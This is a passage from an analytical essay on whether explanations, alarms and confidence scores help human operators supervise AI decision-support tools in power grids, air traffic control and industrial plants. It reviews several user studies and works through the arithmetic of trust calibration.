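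The operator might also catch the problem without an explanation, by reading "close line C" and knowing that a crew is out there. She would then need another remedy. The power stations could cut their output by 20 MW while generators in the city raise theirs by the same amount. Lines A and B would then carry 100 MW together, which either could just carry alone. This would probably cost more and leave no margin, but it would keep the crew safe. An assistant that displayed both remedies would let her choose the second without telling the software why.

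Some developers call the results of the checks an "explanation." In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), an AI system plans how to reconnect customers after an outage on a small test network. In one case, the explanation was that the plan was feasible, caused no voltage violations or line overloads, restored one critical load, and scored higher than the other candidates. This is closer to a justification, since it leaves out how the AI found the plan. An operator can verify every item on the list but learns nothing about limits that are missing from it.

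Explanations therefore help less with checking constraints than the loan example suggested. Even for a limit that nobody has written down, an explanation helps only if it reminds a person of information the system lacks.

### An engineer who preferred the manual

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed ACAT, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool, to recommend remedies when contingency analysis finds a problem. ACAT compares the current state of the grid with states known to be stable and searches for actions that would move the grid to one of them. A neural network then checks whether those actions might cause new violations. The tool displays the actions as text on a large monitor.

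Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested ACAT in a replica control room with a single participant. He was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of real-time operation, according to a companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022). After some training, he solved seven scenarios on a standard test grid, both with ACAT and without it, when he had only an operations manual and his own knowledge. The researchers recorded his speed, how much he changed the grid and which violations remained. They also estimated his mental effort from his heartbeat and asked how much he trusted the tool.

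ACAT made no clear difference to his performance. He was slower with it in four of the seven scenarios, and he solved one of the other three from memory. In most scenarios he removed every violation with or without it. In five scenarios he trusted ACAT less than the manual on every component of the questionnaire. The averages were 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual. He said interpreting the recommendations took him longer than solving the problem without them.

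Two of the participant's complaints concern constraints. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. An operator who has to look up which line a recommendation refers to is less likely to remember that a crew is working on it. ACAT also recommended load shedding (cutting off customers) too often. The manual treated this as a last resort. It ruled out load shedding when a predicted voltage was below 92% of normal, and permitted it only below 90%, if the voltage might collapse. The participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. The manual was written for people, and the obvious fix is to program its rules into the tool.

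In one scenario, he simulated a remedy on the study copy of the grid and found that it left no violations. He was confident that he could leave out one switching step, so he carried out a shorter plan than the one he had simulated on the console that stood for the real grid. The shorter plan left violations that the researchers scored at 79, compared with 46 when he had worked without ACAT.

Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making such a system more transparent may not be enough to build trust, and that the recommendations need to improve. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. They compared working with ACAT to working without it, but did not test ACAT with and without an explanation. The participant was also new to the test grid, the manual and the tool. In two scenarios he performed better with ACAT, as measured by how little he changed the grid, but still rated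 the tool below the manual. A good explanation might have corrected that distrust, or it might have shown him sooner that much of the advice was poor.

### Eight operators and a choice of plans

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has an AI-based tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool looks for congestion up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to reroute power by changing connections inside substations. It offers operators several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, whereas ACAT offered a single procedure. The developers hope that weighing evidence for and against each plan will make operators less likely to accept bad advice or dismiss good advice.

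Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Operators differed in how much transparency they wanted.

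Three of the eight then did broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. The three rated the workload at 0 out of 100 and usability at 92. The researchers had picked two of them for doing so well on the first tasks, so the results may make the tool look better than it is. All three used it almost exactly as its designers expected. They sometimes skipped the last step, a drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping the drawing saves time on a familiar plan, but an operator who does so could miss an unexpected switch.

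The study shows that TenneT's operators can use GridOptions easily, but it cannot show whether the tool improves their decisions, because nobody did the tasks without it. Nor can it show whether they would reject a bad plan, because, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the AI never gave poor advice in the tests. They add that results might differ during a stressful shift. A controlled trial could settle both questions, and researchers have run trials in other kinds of control room.

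### An alarm in place of a reason

An operator who receives many recommendations has no time to study the reasoning behind each one. Marot and colleagues propose that an AI agent running the grid should instead send an alarm when it has low confidence in its own actions. The operator could leave the agent alone most of the time and take over when an alarm comes. This proposal resembles the Knowledge Limits principle in the NIST report. The alarm identifies one of three regions of the grid but doesn't otherwise describe the problem.

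Marot and colleagues tested the idea in a 2021 competition that attracted 100 participants. Each agent ran a simulated grid for up to a week at a time, in five-minute steps, while an opponent program disconnected about one line a day. The agents could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and also change the output of power plants. A run failed when the grid no longer met all demand.

An agent that sent alarms constantly would catch every failure and be useless. The organisers therefore gave each agent a budget, α, to represent the operator's available attention. Each alarm cost 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 a day up to a maximum of 3. As a day has 288 steps, the budget at the next step was

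αₜ₊₁ = αₜ − 1 after an alarm

αₜ₊₁ = min(3, αₜ + 1.5/288) otherwise

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, because a later one would leave the operator no time to study the problem. The ideal was 35 minutes. An agent got 100 points for avoiding failure and up to 100 for a valid alarm before a failure, or at most 67 if the alarm named the wrong region. It lost 200 points for a failure without a valid alarm. These points made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

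The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 test weeks and sent a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, so an operator who relied on it would have had no usable warning of the other three blackouts. The runner-up sent a valid alarm before four of its eight failures. False alarms were also common. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 130 days it kept the grid running, compared with eight failures.

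Most of the alarms came from simple rules. The winner searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm if it found none. Marot and colleagues suspect that some of the well-timed alarms were luck, because the agents had used up their budget and could not send a later one. They also tried adding their own alarm rules to two other agents:

| Alarm rule | Agent that takes no action | Agent that searches for remedies by simulation |
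|---|---|---|
| Alarm if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus an N-1 simulation of likely line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The figures are the number of month-long scenarios with a successful alarm. The N-1 simulation helped both agents, but the more capable one much less. A capable agent fixes the simple problems itself, so its remaining failures have complicated causes and are harder to predict. This suggests that alarms may not get easier as agents improve.

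Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough and suggested training a model to send the alarms. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna and Hassouna, 2024) reports a model that predicts grid agents' failures with 82% accuracy. An operator cannot tell from that figure how many of the alarms would be false, because that depends on how rare failures are.

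An operator can take in an alarm within seconds, which is a clear advantage over an explanation. The alarm also addresses her immediate decision, whether to take over. But Marot and colleagues represented her attention with a formula and tested no human operators. An alarm based on predicted overloads also would not warn her about the crew on line C, because every flow in the simulation is within its limit. When an alarm does come, the operator has at most an hour to work out what is wrong, and an explanation might be worth reading then.

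### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded research project (October 2023 to March 2027, about €4 million) on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of dividing work between a person and an AI. The AI may gather information and suggest actions while the person decides and acts. Both may decide and act, in which case each has to keep track of what the other is doing. Or the AI may run whole functions by itself under the person's direction, as long as the person can take back control after a fault. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think the right choice depends on the situation.

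TenneT's operators give switching instructions by telephone and coordinate with colleagues in substations, so somebody has a chance to mention the repair crew. If the AI operates the switches itself, nobody makes that call, and information about the crew has to be in the data.

Besides transparency, the framework requires the AI to report how uncertain it is and let operators explore their own ideas. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared GridOptions with the framework and found several gaps. The tool does not yet quantify uncertainty, and operators cannot enter their own plans to compare with the recommended ones. The second gap matters when a limit has not been written down. If operators could enter plans, one who knew about the crew could enter a plan that keeps line C open, and the tool could test it against all the limits it does have. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest an alert whenever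 the tool recommends an action that operators have not seen before.

The project's published results are mostly software and test methods. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an EU summary of work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload. It includes no figures from operator trials, though the project supported the TenneT study.

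Another project paper, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), tested how well an existing grid agent handles disturbances on a small simulated network. The agent kept the grid running for about 95% of its usual time under one type of disturbance, but scored below 30% on all three measures against a program that had learned how to disturb it. Operators who trusted the agent because of the first result would have been wrong to rely on it in the second case.

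The project now plans to offer alarms and explanations together. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, describes an open-source assistant that combines failure prediction and uncertainty estimates with an explainability dashboard. The partners planned to integrate the components at RTE, the French grid operator, in April 2026, with further releases up to March 2027. LF Energy, an open-source organisation for the energy industry, will host the software, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*.

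### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes such as power and water. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part.

The agencies list lack of explainability as one of ten risks. If staff cannot understand how a model reached an output, they will struggle to diagnose errors, correct them and audit the system. The agencies expect this to lengthen recovery after a fault, make troubleshooting harder, reduce availability and create safety risks. This argument for explainability differs from the one about constraint checking and is probably stronger. A power-flow simulation can show that an action would overload a line, but not whether a broken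 sensor, a change in the plant or an attacker led the model to propose it. An engineer may need to know the cause before turning the system back on.

The agencies therefore advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its outputs, and to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible. But they call it an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for operational technology. They note that the tools are meant to help AI developers understand a model. They don't define "adequate", but they mention elsewhere that control systems can have strict timing requirements and that current AI standards mostly suit office IT.

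Most of the other safeguards in the guidance would work even if nobody understood the model. Owners should test an AI system on separate equipment before using it on a live process. They should also limit how far AI can control equipment without a person involved, and the agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Where an AI system only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For line C, that procedure could include asking who is working on the line. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it.

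While the system is running, staff should define safe operating limits and check its outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear. They should know how often it gives false alarms compared with true ones. This comparison would have counted against the winning agent in the 2021 competition. Staff should also log the system's inputs and outputs, and record its actions separately from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can reconstruct what the AI did even if they cannot explain why.

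The agencies ask owners to prepare for AI failures by setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and by planning how to bypass or replace the AI. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Heavy reliance on AI can also erode the manual skills operators need in an emergency, so the agencies want staff to maintain them.

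## Trials with air traffic controllers and plant operators

The cybersecurity agencies left open whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. Several research groups have shown such tools to air traffic controllers and plant operators, and most asked participants how much they liked the explanations or trusted the tool, or whether they would use it. But a company deciding whether to install one needs to know whether operators using it take the right action more often, catch more of the tool's mistakes, and recover from faults sooner.

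### Heat maps in an air traffic simulator

En-route controllers guide aircraft between airports. When two aircraft would pass too close together, the controller orders one or both to change course. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a program that suggests these orders. The program uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, scores them, and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. The score depends on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are, and how many orders the controller would have to give.

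The researchers compared two displays. The plain one, which they called BlackBox, showed the program's solution, the orders in sequence and the closest distance between the aircraft. The other, a heat map, also showed alternatives that the program had explored. Green areas were safe for an aircraft to fly through, and red areas would bring it within 7 nautical miles of another. A controller who wondered why the program had turned an aircraft right instead of left could see that the left was red. The colours are less helpful for understanding why the program chose one green path over another.

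The 21 participants came from ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Ten were students near the end of their training, and 11 were experts with an average of 15 years of experience. Seven of the experts were instructors and four were former controllers who had moved into research or training, so few if any were controlling live traffic at the time. Each participant used each display twice, and the researchers analysed only the second attempt.

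Participants wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). As a task gets harder, theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves further back tend to weaken, so the researchers measured workload as

workload = theta (frontal) / alpha (parietal)

The researchers measured acceptance by comparing alpha waves on the right and left of the forehead. Some psychologists treat the difference as a sign of whether a person is drawn to something or wants to avoid it. The researchers also used questionnaires to ask participants how willing they were to use the tool and how they expected it to affect their work.

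| Outcome | Heat map compared with plain display | Students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (EEG) | Lower (p = 0.034) | No clear difference (p = 0.454) |
| Acceptance (EEG) | No clear difference (p = 0.070) | No clear difference (p = 0.094) |
| Willingness to use | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected effect on work | No clear difference (p = 0.620) | Higher (p < 0.001) |

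The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and two of the heat map's results are just below that. But testing four outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. The simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which neither result meets. Cartocci and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

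It is also unclear whether the lower workload is an improvement. The heat map may have made the solution easier to check, or the controllers may have checked it less. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record the controllers' speed, accuracy or errors, which could have helped to separate these possibilities. Their suggestion that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions is therefore still a hypothesis.

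The interviews complicate the questionnaire results. Experts favoured the plain display because they worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. They also noted that the algorithm did not fully capture their strategies, such as sharing delays among several flights. Participants thought the heat map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the program proposed something different. That doubt is useful if the program is right but dangerous otherwise, and the experiment did not test how well participants could judge whether it was right.

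### Controllers looking for an agent's mistakes

According to Cartocci and colleagues' summary of *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), explanations are most valuable when controllers disagree with a system's advice or have to document a decision. When the advice matches what they would have done anyway, an explanation is often unnecessary and may overload them. The Toulouse participants similarly thought tools would be most useful if they could call them up on demand in busy or complex traffic.

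In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to watch two AI agents run a simulated sector and comment aloud, and disagreement was common. The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one order at a time, while the other, Falcon, plans the paths of several aircraft together. When an aircraft was selected, both agents highlighted the other aircraft that limited where it could go, and Falcon also drew its plans.

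The highlighting helped controllers find faults in an agent's reasoning. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because another, only 12 knots faster, was catching up with it. At that rate, the gap would take 25 minutes to shrink by 5 nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they could see that Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, but they couldn't work out why. Falcon's fuller plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret.

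Understanding an agent did not necessarily make controllers trust it. They judged it by the standards of good air traffic control, and one described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeated a mistake. That reaction may be appropriate, since an explanation that exposes poor reasoning should lower trust. Researchers who use a questionnaire to measure success by higher trust would count this loss of trust as a failure.

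This study comes closer than the Toulouse experiment to testing whether explanations help people detect errors, but Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They did not report how many errors the controllers caught or missed, or compare the agents with and without the displays. Such evidence may become important for approval because the European aviation regulator's guidance includes the validity of explanations among its objectives. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026), which concerns a simulation of UK airspace, predicts that this evidence will come from people assessing how well the agents plan.

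### The anomaly dashboard at Boxberg

Four or five operators monitor a 900 MW unit of the Boxberg coal power station in Germany. Many shifts are quiet, but when something goes wrong, the operators may have to read hundreds of signals across several screens. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a dashboard meant to help operators find the cause. The engineering company ABB developed it with LEAG, which runs the plant, using ten years of plant data.

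The dashboard relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress sensor readings and then reconstruct them. Because it learned from normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The size of the error provides the anomaly score, and each sensor's share of the anomaly is

share of sensor i = error of sensor i / total error of all sensors

Suppose a coal mill has three sensors, and their errors over a period add up to 6 for pressure, 3 for motor current and 1 for temperature. The dashboard would attribute 60% of the anomaly to pressure, 30% to current and 10% to temperature. A ring chart displays these shares as a feature-importance explanation. An operator who selects pressure sees the measured values next to the network's reconstruction, which approximates normal behaviour. Dix and colleagues class this as a counterfactual explanation, although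 it doesn't give the smallest change that would make the anomaly disappear.

The dashboard also finds similar past anomalies. If a clogged roller mill caused the last one, the operator can check for a clog again. For context, the dashboard lists the alarms that went off during the anomaly. A short paragraph, filled in from a template, summarises the results.

In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators at a training centre, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. They rated most elements from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful), and all five found the dashboard very helpful overall. The ring chart did best among the explanations because it suggested where to send a colleague to inspect the equipment. Operators said the alarm list would save them from searching for the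 relevant alarms, though the developers had doubted its value because the control system already displays every alarm. The developers added the written summary after the interviews, so the operators did not rate it.

The dashboard let users reject an anomaly as false, and the developers planned to retrain the model on this feedback. Operators warned that "chronic dissenters" might reject everything, causing the model to stop reporting real faults. The developers had not solved this problem.

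Dix and colleagues did not test whether the explanations let operators tell real anomalies from false ones, as intended. The ring chart could easily mislead them. A large share for pressure might mean that the mill is clogged or that the pressure sensor is broken, and the sensor that deviates most may be showing an effect of the fault instead of its cause. The operators also gave their opinions to the people who had built the tool, which was running on old data and not in a live plant. According to the European research programme ITEA (2025), partners in the wider research project were launching a German pilot by September 2025 to turn its prototype into a product.

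### Operators who misread the charts

A larger group of operators had more trouble with a similar chart. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators at two sites, eight in copper processing and six in pulp production. The dashboard forecast copper concentration or pulp quality and showed how much weight the model gave each sensor.

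Most operators did not understand the chart of weights at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often took a heavily weighted sensor to be a cause of the predicted change. Some were therefore puzzled that past pulp quality was important for predicting future pulp quality. Past quality is an unsurprising input to a forecast, but it makes no sense as a cause. Copper operators also saw inputs such as the day of the month, which they never use to run the process.

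Other mistakes could affect how operators run the plant. Most participants thought the model would adjust the important inputs by itself to improve the results, when it only made forecasts. An operator who believes this might leave a problem uncorrected, expecting the system to fix it. The dashboard also used ranges to show how accurate past forecasts had been, but some operators read them as limits that the copper or pulp should stay within. Even after the researchers explained the ranges, participants generally didn't use them.

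These results make the high ratings at Boxberg harder to interpret. An operator can find a chart helpful while misunderstanding it, and a 15-minute interview about usefulness may not reveal the misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether operators could predict the model's output, which is a better measure of understanding, but in this paper they discuss only the interviews. A follow-up, *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), tested a new prototype with five operators. The operators preferred a combination of counterfactuals and feature importance to either one alone, but this finding is also about preference rather than understanding.

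### Methanol and nitrogen at Veas

Veas, Norway's largest wastewater plant, removes nitrogen from water to protect the Oslo Fjord. Bacteria turn nitrate into nitrogen gas, and the plant adds methanol to feed them. *Machine learning in wastewater treatment* (2024) describes models of this process in a pilot reactor at the plant. *Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Veas and the Norwegian institute SINTEF, discusses what explanations such models need. It argues that explanations should be targeted and lead to action, and considers what happens when they are inaccurate. It does not report a trial with operators.

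Suppose a model correctly forecasts that nitrate in the treated water will be too high in two hours. An engineer improving the model may want to know how it weighs every input, but the operator on duty needs to know what led to this forecast. She can't change the season, so telling her that it contributed 40% is less useful than telling her that the methanol dose, which she can adjust, is low for the amount of nitrate coming in.

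But a wrong explanation does more harm when operators act on it. If cold water has slowed the bacteria and the explanation attributes the high nitrate to a low methanol dose, the operator will add methanol that the bacteria can't use. The nitrate will stay high, and the extra methanol may pollute the water. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would not reveal the error, because the forecast was right, so someone would have to check the explanation separately.

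Evidence from working operators at Veas may come later. The European project that includes the pilot runs from 2024 to 2028. SINTEF's *FAITH* describes field trials in which models will help adjust the treatment automatically under human oversight. The trials will begin only when the models are mature enough.

### Why nobody has measured the decisions

Some papers demonstrate an explanation method without involving operators. In *Demystifying Cyberattacks* (2024), researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory simulated an attack that falsified data from a solar power system. A model made of many small decision trees detected the attack, and LIME explained the detection. The paper describes the explanation as "actionable", but that depends on what people do with it. Testing this would require giving security staff a mixture of real and false alarms, with and without LIME's explanations,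 and counting how often they responded correctly.

None of the controller and plant studies described here reports how often operators acted correctly, what share of the AI's errors they caught, or how quickly they recovered from a fault. The test of ACAT, the power-grid tool, recorded speed and remaining violations, but it had one participant and did not include a version of the tool without explanations for comparison.

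Such trials are difficult partly because experts are scarce and good systems seldom fail. Suppose controllers accept 30% of wrong recommendations with a plain display and 15% with a display that includes an explanation. Researchers would need about 120 wrong recommendations for each display to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (a rough figure that treats every decision as independent). If the program is wrong once in 200 recommendations, they would need about 24,000 recommendations for each display to get that many errors.

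Researchers can still run a useful trial with a small sample of experts if they plant errors. Twenty controllers could each judge 30 recommendations on each of two displays, with six wrong per display. At three minutes per recommendation, this would take each controller three hours, twice the maximum length of a session in Toulouse. But controllers who find that one recommendation in five is wrong will probably become more suspicious than they would at work, where the program might have been right for months. They also know that a mistake in a simulator can't cause a real collision. Cartocci and colleagues note that simulators cannot fully reproduce the pressure and unpredictability of live traffic, and call for studies in live operations or in shadow mode, where a tool runs alongside real traffic without controlling it.

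Power stations could also run trials using past incidents. Boxberg has ten years of sensor data and a repair log kept by its field operators, so researchers could replay incidents whose causes are known, mix in false alarms, and time how long operators take to identify each cause with and without the explanations.

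## An experiment comparing confidence scores with explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) counted correct decisions, which the trials with controllers and plant operators did not do. They gave online workers a simpler task with known answers and tested whether displaying a confidence score or a feature attribution beside the AI's prediction helped the workers decide when to follow it.

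### Guessing incomes with an AI

Each participant saw a table describing one person from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table listed eight attributes, such as age, marital status, occupation and years of education. The participants were not experts, so an extra column showed how many people in ten with each attribute earned that much (five for executives and managers, for example). Participants still had to work out how to combine the eight numbers.

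The researchers trained a model on 70% of the 48,842 census records, and it was right about 84% of the time on a test set. For the experiment, they drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so that participants would see many cases in which the model was unsure. On these cases, the model was right 75% of the time, and participants were right 65% of the time before seeing any of its output. The researchers deliberately kept this gap small because in an earlier study by Lai and Tan, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Anything that made people in that study follow the AI more often improved their results, even if they followed it blindly.

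The first experiment had 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw some information about the AI, and chose between their prediction and the AI's. They then learned whether each prediction was right. A correct final answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two.

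The experiment varied three things, which made eight groups of nine people. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence score, worded as the number of times in ten that the model is correct on similar people. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Half worked with a model that they knew did not use marital status, because the researchers wanted to see whether people rely less on an AI when they have information it lacks.

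Zhang and colleagues measured trust by what participants did, mainly using the switch percentage, the share of disagreements in which a participant took the AI's answer. For participants who could not see the AI's prediction, it was the share of all cases they handed over to the AI. The researchers also recorded how often the final answer matched the AI's, but this is a weaker sign of trust because it includes cases where the participant and the AI had agreed from the start.

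Participants who saw scores switched more often overall (p = 0.035), mainly when the model's confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the scores made little difference. Participants without scores switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence. So the scores helped people decide case by case whether to trust the model, even when they handed over cases without seeing its prediction. Participants relied on the model that lacked marital status as much as on the full model, which was reasonable because it was only one percentage point less accurate.

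But the confidence scores did not make the final answers more accurate. The researchers had expected participants to be more accurate than the AI at least when its confidence was low, and the participants were not.

### Nine more people and a bar chart

The second experiment replaced the score with a bar chart of Shapley values, the attribution method that Lundberg and Lee adapted. Orange bars showed attributes that pushed the prediction towards a high income, and blue bars showed those that pushed it towards a low one. Nine new people used the chart. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, both of which had seen the full model's predictions, one with a score and one without.

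| Outcome | Score | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Overall switching, compared with neither | Higher (p = 0.011) | No clear difference (p = 0.66) |
| Switching rose with the model's confidence | Yes | No |
| Final accuracy | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Participants who knew how to read the chart could have judged the model's confidence from it, because the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out when the model is unsure. Similarly, Ana could recover her default probability from her attribution by adding the contributions to the average applicant's log-odds and converting the total, but few borrowers would do that. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants checked whether the longest bars made sense instead of whether the bars cancelled out. Marital status often had the longest bar, and being married is a sensible reason to predict a higher income whether the model's confidence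 is 55% or 95%. Some participants may also have found the chart overwhelming or ignored it.

Nine people per group are too few to show that explanations have no effect. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average switching only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. Some of the p-values also look too small. The researchers report p < 0.001 for the difference in switching between the score and the chart, but an overall p of 0.028 for the three groups, and 27 independent people could not produce both. The first test probably counted each participant several times, once per confidence band. The experiment also tested only one type of explanation, drawn in one way.

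Other experiments had similar results, though. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three datasets on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested two types of explanation and found that neither made participants more confident, although they were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

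### Why better-placed trust did not improve the decisions

Suppose a calibrated model judges 100 cases. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9 and 40 a score of 0.6, so it gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. A person who uses the scores sensibly leaves the 60 confident cases to the model and decides the other 40 herself. If h is her accuracy on those 40, the team gets

54 + 40h

cases right. The result depends entirely on h:

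| Her accuracy on the 40 uncertain cases | Cases the team gets right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 74 |
| 60% | 78 |
| 70% | 82 |

In all three rows, she trusts the model exactly when its score is high, but the team does better than the model alone in only one of them.

The participants in the income experiment were in a position like the one in the upper rows. They were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, although the gap was smaller when the model was unsure. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, partly because both had much the same information. Confidence scores made participants switch to the model's answer more often when it was confident, but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases, so the scores changed few answers.

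A person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether she can help the team. Suppose two people working alone each get 72 of the 100 cases right. The first gets 48 right among the cases where the model is confident and 24 among those where it is uncertain. She adds nothing to the team, because the model also gets 24 of the uncertain cases right. The second gets 44 of the confident cases and 28 of the uncertain ones right, which brings the team to 82.

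Even the first person could help if she made different mistakes from the model. On the 40 uncertain cases, both are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, she is right and the model wrong in 40 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6 cases, and the reverse is true in another 9.6. Someone who always knew which of them to believe could therefore raise the total from 78 to about 88. The score can't help her choose, since it is 0.6 for all 40 cases. An explanation might, if it gave her something she could check against what she knows. But if she and the model are wrong on exactly the same cases, an explanation can't help her choose either, because they will always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

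She also has to judge her own accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the same income task with 20 cases, ten with an average score of 0.9 and ten averaging 0.6. Among 94 participants, showing the scores did not improve accuracy. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones.

Ma and colleagues then tested another 117 participants and gave some of them practice, with feedback on whether they had been too confident or not confident enough in their own predictions. The final answers of those who practiced were correct more often than the other participants' and more often than the AI's, which were correct 75% of the time. But they were already at 78% before they saw the AI's advice, and the advice did not significantly raise this. Practice with the correct answers may simply have made them better at predicting incomes.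 They were also more likely than the others to go with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, which led to more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

### What a score of 0.9 leaves out

In the example, six of the 60 cases with a score of 0.9 are wrong. A person who relies on the score will accept all six, because it doesn't distinguish them from the other 54. Experts can also accept errors when they see a score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's uncertainty scores while classifying images of blood cells. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Adding an explanation of why the model was uncertain made them less confident in some wrong predictions, but five participants are too few to establish much.

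The score also doesn't show the cause of an error. A score of 0.6 gives a clinician a reason to hesitate, but if she knew that the model's low confidence came from a blurred image, she could take another one.

A confidence score also doesn't show whether a case resembles the ones the model learned from, as with the loan applicant whose debts were 300% of income. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population, a score of 0.9 may no longer mean that the model is right nine times in ten, though the score would look the same.

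Calibration can also hold overall and fail for a subgroup, as it did for borrowers like Ana and Ben. If the model gets 48 of 50 confident cases right at a large hospital and six of ten at a small clinic, it is still right on 90% of the 60, but the clinic's doctors should treat a score of 0.9 as 0.6. (Calibration within racial groups was one of the issues in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.)

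### Why scores are still worth showing

An operator can take in a confidence score, like an alarm, at a glance. In the income experiment, participants used the scores sensibly even when they could not see the AI's prediction.

It is also easy to test. Anyone with a record of scores and outcomes can group the cases by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average score in the group|

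The model in the example has an error of zero. If it had been right on only 42 (70%) of the 60 cases with a score of 0.9, the error would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The calculation doesn't require access to the model, and developers can often correct the error by adjusting the scores afterwards. There is no comparably simple test of an attribution's faithfulness.

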